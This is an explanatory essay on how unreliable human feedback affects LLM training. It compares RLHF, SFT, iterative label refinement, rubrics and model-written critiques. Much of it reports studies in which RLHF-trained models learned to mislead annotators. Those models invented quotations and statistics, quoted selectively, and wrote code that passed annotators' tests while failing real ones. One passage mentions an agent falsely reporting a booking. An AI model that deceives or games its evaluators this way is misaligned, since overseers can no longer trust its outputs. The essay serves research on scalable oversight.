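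These figures assume that the reward model has learned the exact gap for this question. In practice, it generalises from many pairs, so the effect on any one answer could be smaller or larger. Generalisation can also spread the problem to other subjects. If persuasive falsehoods tend to include precise statistics, for example, the reward model may learn to favour statistics whether or not they are real, and the language model can then invent them in any answer.

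### Do people accept more wrong answers after RLHF?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks whose correct answers they could look up, so that they could compare how often a model was right with how often people thought it was right, before and after RLHF.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people had established the correct answer to each question without a time limit, and the wrong option was the incorrect answer with the most votes. The other task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

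The researchers first used demonstrations to fine-tune two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They then trained both with PPO and a KL penalty, using three different rewards. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage, and a general one trained on comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

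For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a simulated reward instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with people's verdicts, at 0.49.

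The annotators were better qualified than typical crowd workers. For the questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programs, they hired ten university students with Python experience. They had dropped another ten people from each group after a training phase, for reasons including low accuracy and submitting answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

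Annotators had 3 minutes for each question, with access to the passage, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. A typical passage of 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could read only part of it. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Annotators were paid more for accurate verdicts, up to $9 for a program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

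The table shows the results on 250 questions and 250 programming problems. Approval is how often annotators judged an output correct, and the error rate is how often their verdict was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, measured on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
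|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought RLHF had made the models better. With the task-specific reward, annotators' verdicts on the questions became less accurate than a coin toss.

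Error rates rose for most annotators, so a few unusually gullible ones don't explain the change. On the questions, they rose for 71% of annotators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general reward. On the programs, they rose for 90%. Carelessness doesn't explain the change either, because annotators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

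### What made the wrong answers convincing

The researchers read the arguments and the reasons annotators gave for their verdicts. The language models had invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more persuasive. On a question about free-to-read journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An annotator agreed with it and gave the statistics as a reason.

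The trained model also quoted real parts of a passage selectively, which could mislead even annotators who looked up the quotation. Before RLHF, an argument sometimes started in support of one answer and ended in support of the other. RLHF made the arguments more consistent and their reasoning errors subtler, so annotators could no longer spot mistakes as easily.

Wrong programs became harder to catch for similar reasons. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test an annotator wrote, but afterwards some passed every test the annotator tried. One passed all four of an annotator's tests, and the annotator was 100% confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that annotators usually looked for first. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, and annotators found them hard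 to read, so they relied more on their tests.

The programming result partly follows from the reward, because a model trained to pass the two easiest tests will get better at passing easy tests, which are the kind people write. The danger is realistic if annotators do judge programs by such tests, but the experiment didn't train the model on annotators' judgements.

To check whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and tested them on 160 of the problems for each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the earlier models became more misleading because wrong answers could earn rewards, rather than because reinforcement learning always has this effect.

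The study has several limits. Its models are small and now old, and people with more skill or time might have caught more of the errors. Only the general reward came from comparisons. Annotators judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't show how often they would have chosen a wrong answer over a right one if shown both.

### Was the experiment realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but examined the code after noticing that their copies of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

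They found that the program cut the input to under 500 tokens during training, so the language model saw only the beginning of each passage. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, without any of the passage. Since the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

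Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer inputs, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

They also ran a version that kept the newer model and the other changes, but again cut the passages short for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. When they reproduced the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. In this version it did not, so the original result also depended on other details of the set-up.

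The critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real annotators don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

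The second point has some merit, since the annotators in the study could read only part of a passage in three minutes. But they could search it for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The judges in the earlier research that inspired this design didn't see the full passage either, but they had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The paper also didn't mention the missing text, so readers had no reason to think the training was unusual.

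The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Their results therefore don't show how often people would accept wrong answers from the corrected model, and they don't change the fact that people accepted more wrong answers from the original model. They do change what developers should learn from the experiment on questions. It is good evidence that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward can't depend on the truth, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads annotators.

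This criticism applies less to the programming experiment, because the reward came from running the program on real tests and so depended partly on correctness. However, about a third of the problem descriptions were too long and lost their endings, and a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

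Both sides accept that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The critics add that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they distinguish users from paid annotators, who have instructions and may have more reason to check.

### Checking long and specialised answers

A model's answers can be too long or too specialised for annotators to check, even when nobody has trained the model to please them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues encountered this when they studied whether AI models improve their answers when users complain. They had an AI judge decide whether each revision had fixed the problem, then asked two in-house annotators, an experienced annotator and a specialist in code and mathematics, to check a sample of its decisions.

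Checking whether a revision had fixed an error should have been easier than judging an answer from scratch, because in part of the data the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and could tell the annotators what to look for. Even so, the annotators lacked the expertise to assess 16 of the 110 answers they checked in that part. They also reported that they couldn't guarantee that a revision had introduced no new errors, since that would mean checking the entire answer rather than only the known error.

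The researchers also tried having people compare two revisions of the same answer, but found this so difficult that they left human comparisons out of the study. The answers were too long for people to keep track of small details, and their subjects were too varied for any one person's expertise. The paper doesn't measure how often annotators made mistakes. Still, the difficulty suggests that comparisons aren't always the easy option, because a person has to find the flaws in two long answers instead of one.

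AI judges had trouble too. In the pairs selected for this test, only one revision had fixed the inserted error. When a small model wrote the revisions, a much stronger AI judge preferred the corrected one 80.9% of the time. When a more capable model wrote them, that fell to 54.6%, and the judge otherwise preferred the faulty revision or called a tie. Errors that the more capable model couldn't fix by itself were also hard for the judge to notice. Another AI verdict on what had been fixed was used to select the pairs, but human annotators mostly agreed with those verdicts on the inserted errors.

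### How well can people resist a persuasive model?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found little sign that people can sense when a persuasive answer contains false claims. This ability would help protect annotators from being misled. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

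The AI models changed opinions more than every group of people they competed against. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary crowd workers, 5.9 over professional canvassers, and 4.6 over elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours researching the topics. In a separate experiment, an AI model also raised more money for charity than canvassers from a fundraising company.

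The models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted a model to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell which partners were misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the partner had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

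People would struggle to check this many claims in the time they had. At two minutes per claim, checking 37 claims would take 74 minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14. Annotators with a few minutes for each comparison have much the same problem. An answer with many specific claims may look better researched to them while being harder for them to check.

However, the participants weren't annotators and weren't paid to find errors. Most of the conversations were about policies on which there is no correct opinion. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, so the results show what current models can do when asked, not what RLHF teaches them by default. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The link between the number of claims and persuasion rests mostly on a comparison of 13 groups of conversations,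 which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the number of claims would give.

Most of the shift in opinion produced by AI also wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This doesn't protect training data, because an annotator usually records a choice within minutes of reading an answer, when its influence is strongest, and the label stays in the dataset even if the annotator later has doubts.

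## When humans are unreliable, do written examples hold up better than comparisons?

Written examples held up better in the main experiment on this question. Models trained on flawed examples became more accurate than their supervisors, while further training on flawed comparisons added little or nothing. But other researchers have found that comparisons work better when most of them are right, even if all the answers being compared are poor. Which method works better therefore depends on how often annotators pick the better answer and how good the model already is.

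### Can a poor judge write a good answer?

The failures of comparisons aren't in themselves a reason to prefer written examples, because a person who can't judge an answer usually can't write a good one either. An annotator who doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together won't write a reliable answer about them. Five minutes is also too short to properly write or check a summary of a 60-page lease.

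Still, flawed demonstrations may do less damage than flawed comparisons. Writers can stay within what they know, for example by telling the user to ask a pharmacist, while an annotator making a comparison has to judge whatever the model wrote. Writers' mistakes also haven't been selected for being convincing, unlike the mistakes that survive RLHF.

If 60% of people believe a false answer and write it down, SFT teaches a model to give it about 60% of the time. RLHF on the same people's comparisons could raise this to 98%, as in the earlier example with β = 0.1. But SFT's advantage disappears if the developer makes the model always give its most probable answer, since that answer is false. Choosing the most probable answer corrects errors only when people make different ones. For example, if 40% of writers solve a sum correctly and the rest give many different wrong answers, the most probable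 answer is the right one.

### Small models in place of unreliable people

Testing this requires tasks where supervision is poor but the right answers are known. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, mostly used small language models as stand-ins for unreliable annotators. Their tasks were school maths problems, SQL database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe ones that a model should refuse. They checked the maths answers against a key and ran the queries on test databases. For the instructions, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

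The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, and a smaller one always supervised a larger one. To get flawed demonstrations, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct examples and had it answer new prompts. To get flawed comparisons, they trained another copy of it to pick the better of two answers. They then fine-tuned the larger model on the flawed demonstrations and ran several rounds of DPO on it, using new pairs of its own answers each time.

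After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than its supervisor on every task. It was still much less accurate than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so it had learned some of the supervisor's errors. DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

On the maths problems, Ye and colleagues also tried DPO with a perfect judge that looked up the answers. This time DPO improved the model, even when training had started from flawed demonstrations. So flawed demonstrations made DPO less effective, but it failed only when the comparisons were flawed too.

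The experiment didn't test demonstrations and comparisons on entirely equal terms. The small judge was trained on pairs containing a correct demonstration and a poor answer from a partly trained small model. It then had to choose between two answers from a larger model, which is a different and probably harder task. The same small model was used for both roles, but it may not write and judge equally well, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback is better when both are equally reliable.

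### How a model can outdo its supervisor

The SFT result is an example of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI as a way to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

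(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on 22 language classification tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already knows much of what it needs from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. A model that has read a lot of code may be able to recognise a bug even if its teacher often misses one.

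In early experiments, the student also generalised better when its supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' errors, but long training could still teach them those errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels.

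Results were much worse for comparisons. Burns and colleagues trained strong reward models on a weak model's predictions of human preferences, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. The strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the weak model was only slightly weaker. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also raises the concern that a strong reward model's gains may not carry over when the preferences it has to predict change.

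This supports Ye and colleagues' finding that weak comparisons are less useful than weak demonstrations, but only indirectly. The classification tasks used labels rather than written demonstrations, and they differed from predicting preferences in many other ways. Burns and colleagues also never trained a model against the weakly supervised reward models, so they didn't measure how a 10% recovery would affect the answers people see.

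Changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, helped on the classification tasks. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of the methods tested worked in all settings, and the reward models remained far below their ceiling.

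A model may also have more trouble surpassing human supervisors than small-model ones. A future AI will have read an enormous amount of human writing, so it may easily imitate people's mistakes. The strong models in these experiments had also read text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made the models' abilities on those tasks easier to draw out than abilities no human has.

### Why flawed comparisons need a strong penalty

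Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to over-optimisation. They varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, with three kinds of judge: the small model, a perfect judge, and an even mixture of the two. A smaller β worked better with perfect comparisons. With the small model's comparisons, a small β made the trained model worse than the SFT model, and only a narrow range of larger values improved on it.

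A large β limits the damage from wrong comparisons, but it also prevents the model from making large corrections. Suppose an SFT model gives the right answer to a maths problem 10% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. If annotators prefer the right answer 60% of the time, the formula for the trained model gives these results:

| Annotators who prefer the right answer | Right answers before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
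|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 40% | 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

With β = 1, the majority's judgement has little effect, whether it is right or wrong. With β = 0.1, training nearly fixes the problem in the top row and nearly eliminates the right answer in the bottom row. A model trained on flawed demonstrations needs large corrections, so a high β that limits the harm from bad comparisons also preserves the errors the model learned in SFT.

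### Correcting the examples instead of the model

Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
3. Show annotators the old demonstration and the new answer to the same prompt, and keep whichever they choose.
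4. Train a new model from scratch on the updated demonstrations, then repeat the process.

The split matters because a model may reproduce a demonstration it was trained on, including its mistakes. Training the new model from scratch also matters, because then no KL penalty ties it to a model that learned the old mistakes.

To see how weak judgements can still help, suppose that the old demonstration and the new answer are each right 40% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 16% of pairs, and only one is right in 48%. If annotators pick the right answer in 60% of those pairs, the accuracy of the updated demonstrations is

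0.16 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.448,

or 44.8%. If the next model is as accurate as its training data and its errors are again independent, a second round raises this to 49.7% and a third to 54.7%. Annotators who guess leave accuracy at 40%. Annotators who pick the right answer only 40% of the time lower it to 35.2%, so ILR doesn't protect a model from persuasive false answers of the kind described earlier.

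This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the two answers in each pair are right or wrong independently. A model that learns a wrong method from one half of the demonstrations will probably repeat it on the other half. If both answers are right in 30% of pairs instead of 16%, then exactly one is right in 20%, and the same annotators raise accuracy to only 42%.

On the other hand, the new answers may be better than the old ones because of weak-to-strong generalisation. If the new answers are right 50% of the time and the old ones 40%, annotators who guess would raise accuracy from 40% to 45%. Accepting every new answer without asking anyone would raise it to 50%. If errors are independent, annotators improve on that only if they pick the right answer in more than 60% of the pairs where exactly one answer is right.

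When small models supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, ILR improved on SFT and outperformed DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Ye and colleagues say that when supervision is reliable, DPO works well and ILR is unnecessary.

Their explanation is that ILR allows larger changes to the model without over-optimising. Easier comparisons may also have helped ILR. In DPO, the judge chose between two answers from the same model, which are often similar in quality, whereas in ILR the judge compared a small model's demonstration with a larger model's answer. A fairer test of where to use comparisons would give both methods equally accurate judgements.

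### People working against the clock

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people, using general instructions and Llama 3 70B. Workers spent 1 to 2 minutes writing each of the 1,000 demonstrations and had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. ILR again improved the demonstrations and produced a better model than DPO did.

The human study is better evidence about real human errors than the tests with small models, but it doesn't test the worst case. The researchers say the hurried comparisons were fairly reliable, as one might expect if judging is easier than writing. The study supports using decent comparisons to repair hasty demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence about annotators whose comparisons are close to guesses.

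Time pressure is also an imperfect substitute for lack of ability. A hurried writer leaves things out or makes slips they would notice with another minute. Someone who misunderstands how two medicines interact would write the wrong answer however long they had, and might reject a correct answer for the same reason. ILR can't remove a mistake that annotators share with the people who wrote the demonstrations.

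The study also tested DPO rather than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the standard RLHF recipe. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sensitivity to wrong labels as the main obstacle to DPO replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets. If so, PPO might have done better with the same comparisons. But Wen and colleagues trained their models using PPO with a KL penalty, and the models still learned to mislead people, so switching to PPO doesn't remove the problem.

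### Comparisons between two poor answers

The strongest contrary result comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a public dataset of comparisons and removed every answer written by a model roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

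| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made both models worse because it trained them to imitate weaker models. They improved slightly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained them to distinguish poor answers from worse ones.

A simpler experiment shows how a model can go beyond its examples. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO increased it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a new heading, even though the preferred answer in each training pair had only three headings and the rejected one had two. The model learned to add headings, and none of the pairs showed an answer losing because it had too many.

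Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Let a measure how closely a model's decision rule matches the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. When a student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's, the useful part of the training signal is

(a_better − a_worse) × (1 − a_student²).

Only the gap between the teachers appears in the formula, so teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 provide as much useful signal as teachers at 0.9 and 0.7. The student can improve even if it is better than both, as long as the teachers' errors don't reinforce its own too strongly. The proof shows that such reinforcement is rarely a problem when a model has many dimensions and the teachers' errors point in unrelated directions. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors may be more closely related.

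In a larger test, Geng and colleagues always marked the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 comparisons, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

These results involve poor answers rather than poor judgements, so they contradict Ye and colleagues less than they seem to. For the Qwen answers, the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having anyone judge them. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. When the researchers reversed the preferences in a similar experiment, the model got worse. Ye and colleagues likewise found that DPO worked when a perfect judge compared a flawed model's answers.

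The starting models also differed. Ye and colleagues applied SFT to models that had only been pretrained and still had to learn the task and the answer format. Geng and colleagues' models had already learned from good demonstrations, so training on weaker demonstrations could only make them worse. This suggests that flawed demonstrations are most useful early in post-training, before the model performs better than the people who write them.

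When annotators can't judge the answers, developers can sometimes label pairs by source instead, if they know that one source is usually better than the other. DITTO does something similar when it ranks a user's own writing above the model's. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) presents another method, which starts with SFT on a weak model's answers and then uses DPO to improve the result. It gets its better answers by contrasting the weak model before and after post-training. Neither approach works if the developer has no independent way of knowing which source is better, and neither would detect an error that both sources make.

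### What happens with online reinforcement learning?

GRPO is an online method because it scores new answers the model generates during training. Researchers have also tested it with unreliable labels, but mostly by corrupting the answer key rather than by using unreliable human comparisons.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in maths, science and reasoning about graphs. They replaced each correct answer in a random share of the problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as with all of them correct. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama's results in those subjects, and Qwen's on graphs, deteriorated once 50% were wrong.

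The researchers think the difference comes from pretraining, because Qwen had seen far more mathematics. To test this, they gave Llama 3.2 3B extra pretraining on mathematical text, then SFT on detailed worked solutions that reached the right answer. After both steps, the model improved even when 70% of the labels in later training were wrong. SFT on final solutions without the reasoning helped much less. Here demonstrations made later training more tolerant of bad feedback, but the demonstrations were good, so the result doesn't show that flawed ones would do the same.

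These experiments may also overstate how well online training would work despite human error. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as correct ones, so some of Qwen's improvement may have come from abilities it already had rather than from the labels. They also picked the labels to corrupt at random, whereas annotators' errors are usually concentrated on the hardest problems.

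Work on repairing bad labels during online training is recent. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (April 2026) called the problem largely unaddressed. *DE-Venus* (2026) has a separate step for correcting suspect labels while the model trains. Like ILR, it fixes the data instead of relying on the model to tolerate bad labels.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) were training a customer-support agent and had thousands of replies written by human operators. An AI checker could fully verify only 74.8% of the factual claims in those replies against the records available to the agent. Many of the other claims may have been true, since operators could see customer records that the agent couldn't. Imitating such replies would teach the agent to state things it had no way of knowing, as in Schulman's argument about the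 architect of a town hall.

The researchers had a model rewrite the replies using only supported claims, but an agent trained by SFT on the rewritten replies met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained by SFT on selected answers from GPT-5.5. They then used GRPO with a reward for covering the operators' verified claims and avoiding claims that the agent's own evidence didn't support. An AI judge found unsupported claims or other violations in 8.6% of the GRPO agent's written answers, compared with 13.6% for the agent trained on GPT-5.5's answers. In a live trial, human experts found critical errors in 0.9% of the GRPO agent's conversations that they reviewed and 3.1% of the other agent's.

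However, the GRPO agent met the customer's need less often in the offline test, at 71.5%. The baseline imitated another AI model, so these figures don't show how GRPO compares with SFT on the operators' original replies. The reward also didn't use comparisons. The operators' replies were still useful because the checker could keep some of their claims and reject others, which it couldn't have done with only a record of which reply someone preferred.

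## What can restore the check that annotators cannot make?

Iterative label refinement generally needs annotators who pick the right answer more often than the wrong one. When annotators can't do this, a developer has to improve their judgement or find another way to check the answers. Automatic checks are the most reliable, but they don't exist for most everyday questions. The alternatives can help people find errors they would have missed, though each still depends on a person or a model judging correctly. Which alternative to use depends on whether annotators lack time, knowledge or the relevant facts.

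### Experts with more time

Giving people time to read helps when the answer is in the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used hard questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues also used. People who saw only the question and two possible answers got 60% right. Khan and colleagues expect people who can read the passage to get at least 89% right.

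Extra time helps much less when someone doesn't know the subject. In 2023 David Rein and others tested this with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average, with full access to the web, and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject got 65%.

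Experience doesn't guarantee a thorough check either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI contractors review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and look things up. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than AI models did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

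Experts also disagree. If each GDPval grader is right about 82% of the time, as estimated earlier, and their errors are independent, a majority of three would be right about 91% of the time. But three reviews take about 81% as long as doing the task from scratch, so the panel would lose most of the time that judging is supposed to save. And a panel can't settle a disagreement about what counts as good work.

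Eventually a model's answers may be better than the ones experts would write. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians tried to improve on AI models' replies. They succeeded with models from autumn 2024, but on average could not improve on replies from models released in April 2025. A developer therefore can't assume that an expert would notice what is missing from a reply. The physicians may still have been able to judge the replies, though, since people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written.

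### Criteria that experts write once

A rubric is a list of criteria for answering one prompt, with points for each. An expert can write it once, and a model can then use it to grade any number of answers. In the simplest version, the score is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a pharmacist knows that the two medicines in the earlier example are dangerous together. The rubric gives 6 points for saying so, 3 for telling the user to call a pharmacist before stopping either one, and 1 for plain language. The clear but false answer scores 0.1, and the blunt "no" scores 0.7. The grader can apply this rubric without medical knowledge, because it only has to check whether an answer contains the warning.

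*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such scores in reinforcement learning, and points out that an ordinary automatic check, such as whether the answer matches the key, is a rubric with one criterion. Its best method achieved a relative improvement of up to 28% on HealthBench over training on a single overall rating. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the test measured much the same thing that the training rewarded. The improvement doesn't show whether physicians who had never seen the criteria would prefer the new answers.

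Rubrics bring back expert writing, in the form of criteria instead of full answers. A pharmacist who writes the criterion "warns against taking these together" has already supplied the most important part of a demonstration, and has to know as much as someone writing the full answer. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, AI models wrote the training rubrics, but they worked from reference answers, which supplied the expertise.

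The expert's work is easier to reuse, though. If writing a rubric takes as long as doing a GDPval task, it uses as much expert time as 3.7 comparisons. The rubric then saves expert time from the fourth answer onwards, provided a model can grade reliably. Mercor's project used expert time up front in this way.

Later work has extended rubrics in several ways. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that collects criteria from the web for open-ended questions. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss. In one study it covers, combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), evaluators have also used expert rubrics to assess research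 replication and high-stakes professional reasoning.

A rubric only covers what its writer anticipated. An answer could give the right warning, then recommend a dangerous dose of a third medicine, and lose no points unless a criterion covered doses. HealthBench includes criteria that deduct points for harmful content, but nobody can list every possible mistake. A model trained hard against a rubric may learn to exploit its omissions, which is another form of over-optimisation. A rubric also doesn't give graders facts they can't see. If an AI agent falsely reports that it has booked a hotel, a grader who reads only the message will tick "confirms the booking".

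### Critiques written by a model

A developer can have a model look for errors in each answer instead of listing possible errors in advance. A person then only has to judge whether each criticism is right, which is usually easier than finding the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Annotators looked for flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a long text. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

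To test whether critiques made annotators more accurate, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Annotators found 45% of these flaws with critiques and 27% without (each figure has a standard error of about 5 points). On summaries written by the model, annotators found something to criticise 78% of the time with critiques and 54% without, and critiques lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Critiques made little difference to how long annotators took.

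The critiques also led annotators to accept some bad criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted annotators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of those made without help. But the assisted annotators made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

A model can only help in this way if it can describe the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to each question and comparing three quantities:

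- G, the average quality of the answers it generates
- D, the quality of the answer it picks when asked which is less likely to be flawed
- C, the quality of the answer picked by having it criticise both and a person judge how serious each criticism is

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are good, so G is 60%. If D is 68% and C is 64%, the model can tell good answers from bad ones, but its critiques give the person only half of that 8-point gain. The gap between D and C suggests that the model detects flaws it doesn't explain.

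In the experiments, D and C were both higher than G except when a model couldn't do the task at all. D was higher than C for the summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but lower for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On the summaries, the gap between D and C stayed about the same as models got larger. This may be because larger models still don't put everything they know about an answer into words. A model might also have recognised the style of an annotator who tended to write poor summaries, and picked the other summary without knowing what was wrong with either.

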